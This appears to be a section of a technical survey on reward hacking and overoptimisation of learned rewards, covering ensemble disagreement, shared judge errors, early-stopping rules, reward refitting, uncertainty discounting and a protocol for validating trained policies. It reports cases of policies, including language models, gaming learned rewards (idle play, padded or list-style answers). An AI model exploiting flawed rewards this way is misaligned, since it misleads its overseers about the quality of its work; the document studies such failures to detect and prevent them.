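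*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) optimised a language model against an ensemble. Four language models, including the one in training, judged each solution to a mathematics problem, and the reward was the average of their judgements. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment tested the average judgement and not the disagreement between judges, so their scores may have moved apart as the answers got worse.

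None of these language-model studies gives a detection rate for optimised policies. To measure one, researchers would need to train many policies on learned rewards, fix a threshold for flagging a policy, and only then look at each policy's true score.

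## Why can uncertainty estimates miss a misranked policy?

An uncertainty estimate compares plausible rewards with one another, and it can miss a misranked policy in two ways. The rewards may differ on which policy is better without the lower bounds showing it. Or they may all rank the worse policy higher, so the estimate finds no disagreement.

### Doubt that separate lower bounds hide

In the shooting game, the three training episodes have 1, 3 and 5 hits and survival times of 2, 5 and 8. A reward that counts only hits, one that gives half weight to each, and one that counts only survival all put the episodes in the right order. Suppose we treat these three rewards as equally likely.

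This is close to what the Bradley-Terry formula gives. With β = 1 and equal prior probabilities for the three rewards, the posterior probabilities are 30% for hits only, 34% for half of each and 36% for survival only. Survival only is slightly more probable than hits only, the true reward, because survival times differ more between the episodes, so the survival reward assigns a higher probability to the recorded choices.

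| Policy | Hits only (true reward) | Half of each | Survival only | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Policy B | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Policy C (idle) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Ranking the policies by mean reward gives C, B, A, the reverse of the true order. Ranking them by worst case, which stands in for the 5% lower bound when there are only three rewards, gives B, A, C. The cautious ranking therefore puts the idle policy, C, last but still places B above A, although A hits four more enemies.

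The worst cases of A and B come from different rewards, which can't both be true. A's worst score is 4, which it gets if only survival counts, and B's is 6, which it gets if only hits count. But if only hits count, A scores 10.

A fairer comparison subtracts B's return from A's under each reward before summarising across rewards. The differences are 4, −2 and −8. A scores higher under one of the three rewards, which neither worst case reveals. The average difference of −2 still favours B, but the answer depends on which reward is right, so a comparison that separates hits from survival would be worth collecting.

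The spread of the differences depends on how the two returns vary together:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here each policy's return has a variance of 6. The covariance is −6, because A's return is high under the rewards that give B a low return, so the variance of the difference is 24. If the covariance is positive, separate bounds can instead overstate the uncertainty about which policy is better. A fourth policy with one more hit than A and one more unit of survival would return 11, 8 and 5, compared with A's 10, 7 and 4. The fourth policy's return is exactly 1 higher than A's under every reward, even though the two ranges overlap almost completely.

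Paired differences have another advantage for language models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the preferences it predicts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that if the members of an ensemble have different constants, the minimum and median of their scores become meaningless. Suppose one member scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 13. The minimums are 3 and 1, so the first response wins. Subtracting 15 from both of the second member's scores changes none of its predictions, but the minimums are now −3 and −2, so the second response wins. The differences between the responses are still 2 for the first member and −1 for the second. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores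 in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### A possible reading of Beam Rider

Hidden uncertainty of this kind may have affected the Beam Rider comparison. A paired comparison would only require subtracting one policy's predicted return from the other's under each sampled reward, but Brown and colleagues report only separate figures for each policy.

Brown and colleagues subtracted each ensemble network's average return for checkpoint A from all of that network's returns. The ensemble still gave false alarms about good policies in Beam Rider, so paired differences can mislead too.

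We can roughly estimate how much doubt a paired comparison would have shown in the 2,000-step test. If each policy's returns are normally distributed across the sampled rewards, the 5% lower bound is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the published figures imply standard deviations of about 18.2 for the learned-reward policy and 10.5 for the true-reward policy. The learned-reward policy leads by an average of 68.1 − 36.7 = 31.4. The uncertainty in that lead also depends on the correlation between the two policies' returns, which we don't know.

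| Correlation between the two returns | Standard deviation of the lead | Share of sampled rewards that prefer the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 28.7 | 14% |
| 0 | 21.0 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 15.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 7.8 | under 0.01% |

On this estimate, at most about one sampled reward in seven gave the higher rank to the policy that scored more points. The true share could be higher if the returns are far from normal. Still, most of the sampled rewards seem to have ranked the wrong policy higher, so hidden uncertainty probably explains only a small part of the result, and nobody has established that it explains any.

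### Rewards that the posterior leaves out

A posterior divides probability among the rewards it includes, and every other reward gets zero. In Bayesian REX, it includes only weighted sums of 64 features. If the features don't record whether a shot hit anything, no choice of weights can reward hitting. If they record two conditions separately, no weighted sum can give a reward only when both hold. The features also come from a single trained network, and the posterior doesn't include any uncertainty about them.

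Removing the hits-only reward from the shooting game shows what this does to an uncertainty estimate:

| Policy | Half of each | Survival only | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Policy B | 9 | 12 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Policy C (idle) | 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The idle policy now has the highest mean and the highest worst case. The paired differences no longer help either, because both remaining rewards rank C above B and B above A. The estimated uncertainty is lower than before only because the correct reward is missing.

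More data would not necessarily help. Suppose a judge watches the idle policy and correctly ranks it below the training episode with one hit. If the posterior includes the hits-only reward, this comparison raises that reward's probability above 99.9%, removing the doubt that scarce data had caused. If the posterior excludes that reward, the same comparison instead raises the probability of the half-of-each reward above 99.9%. The disagreement disappears, but the half-of-each reward still ranks the policies C, B, A.

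Statisticians call this second problem misspecification, which means that the truth is not among the possibilities the method considers. The half-of-each reward predicted badly as a result, giving the judge's actual choice a probability of only 0.02%. But a posterior only compares rewards with each other, so a reward that predicts badly can still receive nearly all the probability if the others predict worse. To notice the problem, someone has to check the rewards' predictions against new choices.

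Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels. For example, if two summaries are equally good, people will split evenly between them however many labels we collect. Misspecification need not appear as either kind, as in Bastani and colleagues' dose example, which had neither noise nor a shortage of data.

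### Errors that all the judges share

An ensemble need not rely on one fixed set of features, because its members can be separate networks. But they can still make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab work out how much of an ensemble's error its disagreement can reveal. They consider J judges, which may be reward models or language models, each scoring the same responses. A judge's score is the true quality of the response plus an error, and in the simplest case the error has two parts:

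error of judge j = c + uⱼ

Judge j's error is the sum of c, which is the same for every judge, and uⱼ, which is specific to that judge. Averaging the judges' scores shrinks the individual parts but leaves c unchanged. Subtracting one judge's score from another's removes c, so disagreement between judges measures only the errors they do not share.

If every judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error of the average score has variance

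σ² × [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ]

The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is

σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

This second formula assumes that no judge is consistently more generous than the others on a prompt. For five judges, the two formulas give:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average score | Expected disagreement | Number of independent judges with the same error variance |
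|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ² | 0.16σ² | 1.2 |

The two variances always add up to σ², so as the correlation rises, the visible disagreement shrinks and the average contains more error that we can't see. At a correlation of 0.8, the average has more than four times the error variance it would have with independent judges, while the disagreement is only a fifth as large. Adding judges hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would leave an error variance of 0.8σ².

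This matters more when we use the average score to choose among many responses. Afrin and Shihab apply to the average score the √(2 ln K) limit on the largest of K errors, which holds when the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With 32 responses, and leaving aside any constant error on the prompt, the chosen response's score exceeds its quality on average by at most 2.6σ for a single judge, 1.2σ for five independent judges, and 2.4σ for five judges with a correlation of 0.8.

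Low disagreement could mean that the judges are all accurate or that they are all wrong together. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone are not enough to tell which is true. The table shows three judges' scores for two responses, with two possible truths consistent with those scores.

| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three judges | 7, 8, 9 | 5, 6, 7 |
| True quality if the judges share no error | 8 | 6 |
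| True quality if they all overrate X by 3 and underrate Y by 3 | 5 | 9 |

X is better in one case and Y is better in the other, but every score is the same in both. Anything we calculate from the scores, such as their average, minimum or disagreement, must therefore also be the same. More generally, the proof shows that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged.

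Learning about shared error therefore requires either an assumption about its form or information from outside the ensemble, such as known answers. But an outside check has its own errors. If these have variance τ² and are unrelated to the judges' errors, measuring the judges against the check adds τ² to their apparent shared error and leaves their disagreement unchanged. Two checks whose errors are also unrelated to each other can remove this excess. The judges' errors are measured against each check separately, and the checks' noise cancels in the covariance between the two sets of results. In a simulation where the true error variance of the average was 0.625, this method came within 0.002 of it, while a single check gave a figure that was too high by about τ².

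Suitable checks may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible checks. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

The same researchers also measured the errors of four reward models built from three families of language model. Averaging the four reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent reward models would. This figure may be too low because the researchers checked the four against a single outside reward model, whose noise counts as error the four share.

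### What ensembles missed in language models

In an early experiment, Gleave and Irving found that disagreement within an ensemble of reward models was a weak guide to the ensemble's error. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer, but for this experiment they took the labels from another reward model, so they knew the correct probability of every label. The correlation between an ensemble's disagreement on each pair and the size of its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, with 42 members. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error.

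Yet the reward models' predictions were well calibrated. When they gave one summary in a pair an 80% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 80% of the time. Good calibration on average does not reveal which predictions are wrong. Using the ensemble's disagreement to choose new pairs for people to label worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar, because each began as a copy of the same language model with a new final layer. They studied only summaries and did not optimise a policy against the ensemble.

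Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did optimise against ensembles, and reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the labels and the gold score. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers optimised against the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

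Using the lowest score or the penalised average prevented over-optimisation in best-of-N, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

Disagreement did give a warning in these experiments, as the variance among the members' scores nearly tripled when Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the plain average. The policy had moved towards responses that some members overrated and others did not. But the members learned from another reward model's labels, and they may share errors more or less often when the labels come from people.

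Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with human preference data for two of their three tasks. To separate the sources of shared error, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed more when choosing the best of many responses. Among the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, two reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 16 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two from different runs.

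Reward models from the same pretraining run also share errors that selection exploits. When one of the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from different runs gave them 2.35. Checking the scores against a model from the same run would therefore have revealed a gap of 0.25, less than half the 0.53 revealed by models from different runs.

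Even ensembles with different pretraining missed several kinds of reward hacking. In a helpful-assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's average score, about half of the model's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of the five members used alone. In a summarising task, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the original text. When the researchers instead rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors less likely.

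Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Members often score borderline cases differently, but they may all extend the same pattern to unfamiliar ones. Suppose three reward models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every ten extra words. A response with ten extra words gets bonuses from 0.9 to 1.1, while one with 500 extra words gets 45, 50 and 55. The spread is fifty times larger, but so is the lowest bonus, so the longest response still ranks first when each response is judged by its lowest score. The idle policy in Seaquest went undetected in much the same way.

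### Why more members may not help

Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) analysed a language model trained on the average score of an ensemble of n reward models, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. They treated each ensemble member as the result of a separate, randomly chosen training run. They proved that as n increases, the language model's true return approaches that of a model trained on the average reward over all possible runs, with the expected gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. The ensemble therefore does as well as the true reward if that average is correct, but it converges to the policy that the biased reward favours if the training runs share a bias.

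The earlier example with three responses illustrates both cases. A flawed response starts at 1% and has a true reward of 0. At a penalty of 0.25, training on the true reward gives a true return of 0.84.

| Learned reward for the flawed response | Average true return with one reward model | True return with a very large ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in every training run | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half | 0.49 | 0.77 |

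Adding ensemble members doesn't help when every run makes the same mistake, but averaging recovers most of the loss when only half of the runs make it. The members would agree perfectly in the first case, even though it is worse, and disagree strongly in the second.

The theorem is about very large ensembles, so it is little guide to how well five members will do. The gap also depends on a constant that can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. In this example, the proof's upper bound on that constant is about 36 million. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally and relied on the earlier studies for evidence of the effect.

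### How much diverse ensembles still help

Shared errors do not make ensembles useless, because real reward models also make errors of their own. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the response chosen by best-of-N beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. These are the results for the largest ensembles, using the average score:

| Reward used to choose the response | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
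|---|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

For summaries, the ensemble with different pretraining cut the share of failures by about a third, from 14.7% to 10.0%.

The benefit was also clear when reinforcement learning went too far. Using the smallest reward models in the summarising task, the researchers lowered the drift penalty from 0.1 to 0.01. The larger reward model's score fell by 1.39 with a single reward model, by 0.92 with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and by 0.45 with an ensemble from different runs. The more diverse ensemble avoided about two thirds of the drop but still over-optimised.

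The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on these data, as a judge. Its judgments also favored the results from ensembles, but they revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model had.

Coste and colleagues report larger gains. With best-of-N, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were flipped. In reinforcement learning with these noisy labels, preventing over-optimisation took a drift penalty 20 times as strong with a single reward model as with the conservative ensembles, and the stronger penalty noticeably reduced performance.

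The benefit was smaller in Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average of five reward models raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points over choosing by a typical one of the five (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

These gains do not show that disagreement is a reliable warning, because averaging alone reduces the errors that ensemble members don't share. Penalising disagreement clearly helped in Coste and colleagues' tests with noisy labels, where the plain average over-optimised in best-of-N. But in Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-N tests, the plain average usually matched or nearly matched the more cautious scores.

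## When can a learned objective be trusted?

An uncertainty estimate can't show that a policy is good, because the learned rewards it is based on may share an error. How much this matters depends on whether we use the learned reward to guide training, to compare policies that weren't trained on it, or to certify a policy that was.

### Three uses that need different evidence

A reward that only guides training doesn't have to match the goal. The best reward for Singh and colleagues' simulated bird put far more weight on novelty than on eating, although the goal was to eat. Such a reward should be judged by how well the resulting policies do on some other measure. Good results with one learner are evidence only about similar learners, since in Shang and colleagues' experiments the same reward model improved one language model and badly damaged another.

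Before using a learned reward to compare policies that never trained on it, we need evidence that it ranks policies of that kind correctly. In Beam Rider, the learned reward ranked four human recordings correctly but misranked the two trained policies over the opening of the game. Its correct ranking of human play was no evidence that it could judge a policy trained to score highly. The number of policies compared also matters, because picking the highest-scoring policy from thousands is a form of optimisation.

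Certifying a policy that was trained on the reward is harder, because training tends to produce a high score whether or not the policy is good. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. If 95% of good policies and 95% of bad ones reach the required score, a pass leaves the odds even. If a different check passes 95% of good policies but only 20% of bad ones, a pass raises the probability that the policy is good to 83%. A useful check is one that a bad policy would probably fail, so the reward used to train the policy is a poor choice.

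An outside measure is independent enough if the behaviour that raises the learned reward doesn't also raise the measure when the policy is bad. This can fail in several ways:

- Someone has already used the measure for training or selection. A test that picked the best of 100 checkpoints has become part of the objective.
- The measure shares the reward's sources. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data revealed less reward hacking than a language model that had not seen those data. Similarly, a second group of hurried judges will probably accept the same convincing wrong answers as the first.
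- The measure misses the failure. In the Feeding task, the distance from spoon to mouth doesn't show whether the robot has spilled the food.

The measure doesn't have to be perfect. A noisy count of completed tasks can expose a policy that completes almost none.

### Stopping before the true return falls

One safeguard is to end training while the learned reward is still a good guide. Karwowski and colleagues turn their geometric picture of Goodhart's law into a rule for when to stop. It requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the learned reward and the true one. Before each training step, the designer divides the gain in learned return by the distance the policy would move, measured by the change in its occupancy measure. Training stops at the first step where

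gain ÷ distance < sin θ × length of the learned reward's direction

The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, so anyone using the rule should follow the formal result instead.

The rule stops training when the next step would lower the return under at least one reward within the angle θ of the learned reward. If the gain per unit of distance never rises during training, as in steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on the training path that has the highest worst-case return over those rewards.

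In the flat version of the shooting game, the learned reward is 45 degrees from the true one. Divided by the length of the reward's direction, the gain per unit of distance is 1 until the path reaches the edge, 0.32 from there to policy B, and 0.14 from B to the idle policy C. The result depends on the angle that the designer assumes:

| Assumed limit on the angle | sin θ | Where training stops | Hits |
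|---|---|---|---|
| 45° (correct) | 0.71 | Edge between A and B | 7.3 |
| 15° | 0.26 | Policy B | 6 |
| 5° | 0.09 | Policy C | 0 |

If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy can be as bad as it would have been without the rule.

The rule can also stop training too soon. The learned reward giving 0.8 for each hit and 0.2 for each unit of survival is 14 degrees from the true reward, and training on it to the end produces policy A, which gets 10 hits. Given the correct angle, the rule stops at 8.8 hits, because further training would have lowered some other reward within 14 degrees of the learned one.

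Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same small environments in which they had measured Goodhart's law. It prevented every fall in the true return, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close together. They conclude that the rule suits cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

The rule would be difficult to apply to a large system because a designer would have to estimate the occupancy measure by running the policy many times, which takes a lot of resources and gives a noisy estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. But a designer who can get enough expert judgements to put an upper bound on the angle can probably use experts to check the policy directly.

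### Refitting the reward to the current policy

A designer can refit the reward as the policy changes instead of keeping the policy close to the data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a way to do this without collecting new labels.

A reward model is usually an approximation, and the best approximation for one set of responses may not be the best for another. For example, a straight line fitted to one part of a curve has the wrong slope elsewhere, however many points we collect from the first part. Ackermann and colleagues show that ordinary training may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of the original model's responses.

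Their method gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the model now writes. Let π₀ be the original language model, π the current one, and y₁ and y₂ the two responses in a pair. The pair's weight is

[ π(y₁) / π₀(y₁) ] × [ π(y₂) / π₀(y₂) ]

If the current model is twice as likely to write the first response and three times as likely to write the second, the pair counts six times as much. The researchers refit the reward with these weights, continue training the policy on it, and repeat. They also change the drift penalty to measure distance from the policy's previous version instead of from the original model, since the refitted reward should be most accurate near that previous version.

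A larger reward model supplied the labels and also judged the results. The figures show how often it preferred the trained model's response to a reference response:

| Task | Language model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With refitting, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
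| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied the labels and judged the summaries instead, the figure rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from refitting the reward. In another set of single runs, ordinary training scored 59.6%, changing the reference point of the drift penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The penalty change accounts for about two thirds of that gain. The reweighting was also extremely weak. The researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 because the exact weights vary so much that a few pairs could dominate. A pair that has become a million times as likely under the current model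 then counts only about 1.4% more than one whose probability hasn't changed.

Reweighting old comparisons also can't add information they lack. If no recorded episode in the shooting game shows an idle player, we can't learn the value of idling by reweighting those episodes. Labeling an idle episode provides that information, which is why adding runs of the idle policy to the rankings led the learned reward to rank that policy last in Seaquest and Breakout. Providing the extra labels takes people's time.

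### Discounting doubtful rewards

A designer can also leave the reward as it is and lower the score wherever the reward seems unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-N selection. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network does this badly on unusual responses, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

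cautious score = r̂ − λ × (squared prediction error)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating the penalty costs about as much as calculating the reward.

They had a language model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, write up to 512 answers to each problem in three test sets. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the share of correct answers when each method chose from all 512:

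| Test set | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward alone had peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers to choose from, so the penalty raised the peak and also prevented most of the decline as the number of answers grew. On the other two sets, the reward was so misleading that choosing the most familiar answer worked better than any method that used the reward, even with the penalty.

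Some of the cautious score's benefit may come from detecting a familiar format. In an example Yu and colleagues analyse, the reward's top choice was wrong and lacked the required marker before the final answer. The cautious score's top choice was correct and had the marker, but it answered a different problem.

These results also don't show that the penalty would still work under reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selects from a fixed list, whereas reinforcement learning can search for responses that defeat the penalty. This seems to have happened when Tien and colleagues penalised unfamiliar behaviour in their robot task.

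Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applies a discount during reinforcement learning. When choosing an action, the agent divides its estimated value μ by a number that grows with uncertainty:

discounted value = μ / [ 1 + λ(α σₘ + β σₕ) ]

Here σₘ is the disagreement among five value estimates, σₕ is the disagreement among three simulated human judges, and λ, α and β are fixed weights. The main test was a 10-by-10 grid containing three traps that give a misleading reward. The discount reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274, but training took two to three times as much computation.

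This is weak evidence that uncertainty reveals reward hacking. One of the simulated judges was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so uncertainty was already high there. If all the judges had overrated the traps equally, measuring their disagreement would not have exposed the error.

The agent may also have avoided the traps without doing the task. On a 6-by-6 grid, the discount raised the true return from −19.8 to −4.0, but an agent that uses all 40 steps at −0.1 each, without touching a trap or reaching the goal, also gets −4.0. Singha's figures are inconsistent, since the agent's observed return was 9.1, which would fit an agent that reached the goal. The paper gives the gap between the observed and true returns as 3.2, but 9.1 and −4.0 are 13.1 apart.

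### Training on many rewards at once

Averaging the plausible rewards and subtracting a penalty still produces a single number for the policy to maximise. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the rewards separate. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, and each plausible reward R counts only the response it scores highest. Training maximises the average of these top scores:

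E over R of [ max( R(y₁), R(y₂), …, R(yₙ) ) ]

This encourages the policy to produce at least one good response under each reward. In the simplest case, the rewards are equally likely, and each gives 1 to its own best response and 0 to every other. If n is at least 2, the optimal policy then produces these best responses equally often.

In the shooting game, suppose we again treat hits only, survival only, and half of each as equally likely rewards. Training on their average leads to the idle policy C, which never hits anything. If n = 2 and the agent can choose any of the three policies in each episode, the new objective is highest when the agent plays like A in 29% of episodes, like B in 11% and like C in 60%. It then averages 3.5 hits. The agent does better because it no longer depends entirely on one reward being right, but it is still idle in most episodes.

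GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with eight judges per problem. Depending on the setting, six, three or one of the judges had the correct answer, and the language model wasn't told which. In all three settings, the method handled the wrong judges better than ordinary training did. It also handled them better than training on the lowest of the eight judgements, or on their average minus their standard deviation.

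It also solved more problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct. This measure favours a policy that gives varied answers. The gain is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the correct answer, so the method relies less on the learned reward and more on a later check.

### Can cautious training make reward hacking worse?

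Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution in one stage of training increased reward hacking in the next. They first trained a language model, Qwen3-14B, offline, on a fixed set of preference comparisons, using a parameter β to control how closely it stayed to its original version. They then trained it online, on its own new answers to GSM8K problems, using the average score of three small reward models.

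To measure the damage, they divided the learned reward and the share of correct answers by their starting values, then added up the amounts by which the scaled reward exceeded the scaled share of correct answers during online training. The total rose from 31.1 at the lowest β to 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest. They suggest that cautious training narrows the model's answers to ones on which the reward models disagree, which leaves more errors to exploit.

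The evidence for this is weak. It consists of one total for each of three values of β. Three totals would be in increasing order by chance one time in six, so they can't support the paper's claim of statistical significance at the 5% level. The value of β also set the strength of the drift penalty during online training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier caution.

The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. The variety of the model's answers, measured by entropy, was almost the same at every β (0.81 to 0.82). The most cautious model's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data. The paper states that a higher β can't increase variety, but its proof shows that a higher β can't reduce it.

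The measure of damage may itself have produced the pattern. At the lowest β, the least cautious setting, the difference between the two normalised scores fell to about −3 million at one point. This could happen if the model got every answer in the first batch wrong, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by a tiny constant. Every later batch with a correct answer would give a huge negative difference, which counts as zero damage. The model may therefore look safe at this setting only because of its first batch.

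The experiment is a good reason to test a model again after online training, however cautious the earlier training was, but not a good reason to make the earlier training less cautious. It also provides little evidence about early stopping or discounting, which limit how far a policy can exploit the reward it is currently training on.

### An aid to training or a specification?

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost all pairs of rewards are hackable. They suggest that learned rewards are "perhaps best viewed as auxiliaries to policy learning". On this view, designers should use a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it. They should not treat the reward as a statement of what they want, and should not optimise it as far as possible.

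One argument against trusting a learned reward is that nobody can predict which policies training will reach. A reward that has worked well so far may fail when a better algorithm finds behaviour that earlier ones missed. In HalfCheetah, for instance, an improved search found that the robot could turn cartwheels, which raised its score so much that it broke the simulator.

A hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues note that designers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice, with some care, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from their strict definition. Validation also relies on an imperfect measure, but such a measure is more reliable for judging one finished policy than as the target of a search over many. In the earlier example with random errors, a score that nearly always ranked the better of two policies higher usually failed to find the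 best of 101.

People more optimistic about learned rewards can point to three remedies, one of which is to build better reward models. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models allow more optimisation before the true score falls. In the shooting game, any learned reward close enough to the true one leads to the best policy. Learned rewards also have an advantage over imitation, because they can train a policy to do better than the people who supplied the data.

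Yu and colleagues answer that examples of good responses are fairly easy to collect for this remedy, but listing every way of exploiting a reward is impossible in practice. Progress may also be slow, because extra comparisons raised the peak true score only gradually in Aouad and colleagues' experiments.

Another remedy is to keep collecting human feedback as the policy changes, so that the new labels address the reward's current errors. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' simulations, this repaired flawed rewards with relatively few preferences. It fails if the judges make the same mistake each time, such as preferring a confident wrong answer. The policy can also still get worse if training continues after the last round of labels, as happened in the insulin simulation after longer training on a repaired reward.

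The remaining remedy is to use several independent checks and require a policy to pass all of them. If each of three checks passes 20% of bad policies and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of bad policies pass all three. But if 10% of bad policies exploit a weakness that all three checks share, at least 10% pass all three, more than twelve times as many, even though each check can still pass 20% overall. The checks also lose their independence if designers train on them.

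Skalse and colleagues have the stronger case on certification, mainly because reversals have been measured in Reacher, Feeding and Beam Rider. Their theorem shows only that reversed pairs exist, while these experiments show that training produces them. Better rewards and fresh labels may well make reversals rare, as the optimists argue, but a designer would still need a measure independent of the learned reward to know whether a particular policy is an exception.

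### A protocol for checking a trained policy

The following procedure compares a policy trained on the learned reward, πL, with one trained on the true reward, πT. If nobody can compute the true reward, an earlier version of the model can replace πT, and experts with more time and information than the original judges can supply the true scores.

1. Before training, decide how to measure success and set aside test cases that nobody will use until the last step.
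2. Run both policies from the same starting points for the same number of steps, and score every run under both rewards. Then repeat the comparison over whole episodes, because the order may change, as it may do in Beam Rider.
3. Subtract πT's return from πL's under each sampled reward or ensemble member, and record how many favour each policy. If they are divided, look for a new comparison that would separate them. If they all favour πL, continue anyway, because they may share an error.
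4. Collect labels on samples of πL's behaviour, paired with runs of πT. Before refitting the reward, check how many of these labels it predicts correctly. This can expose an error that does not affect its accuracy on the old data.
5. Add the new labels to the data, refit the reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the reward predicts fresh labels on the newest policy's behaviour about as well as it predicts labels on the older data.
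6. Measure success directly on the cases set aside in step 1. If the policy succeeds in 300 independent cases without a failure, its failure rate on cases of that kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If the policy fails and the designers train it further in response, they need new test cases for the next version.
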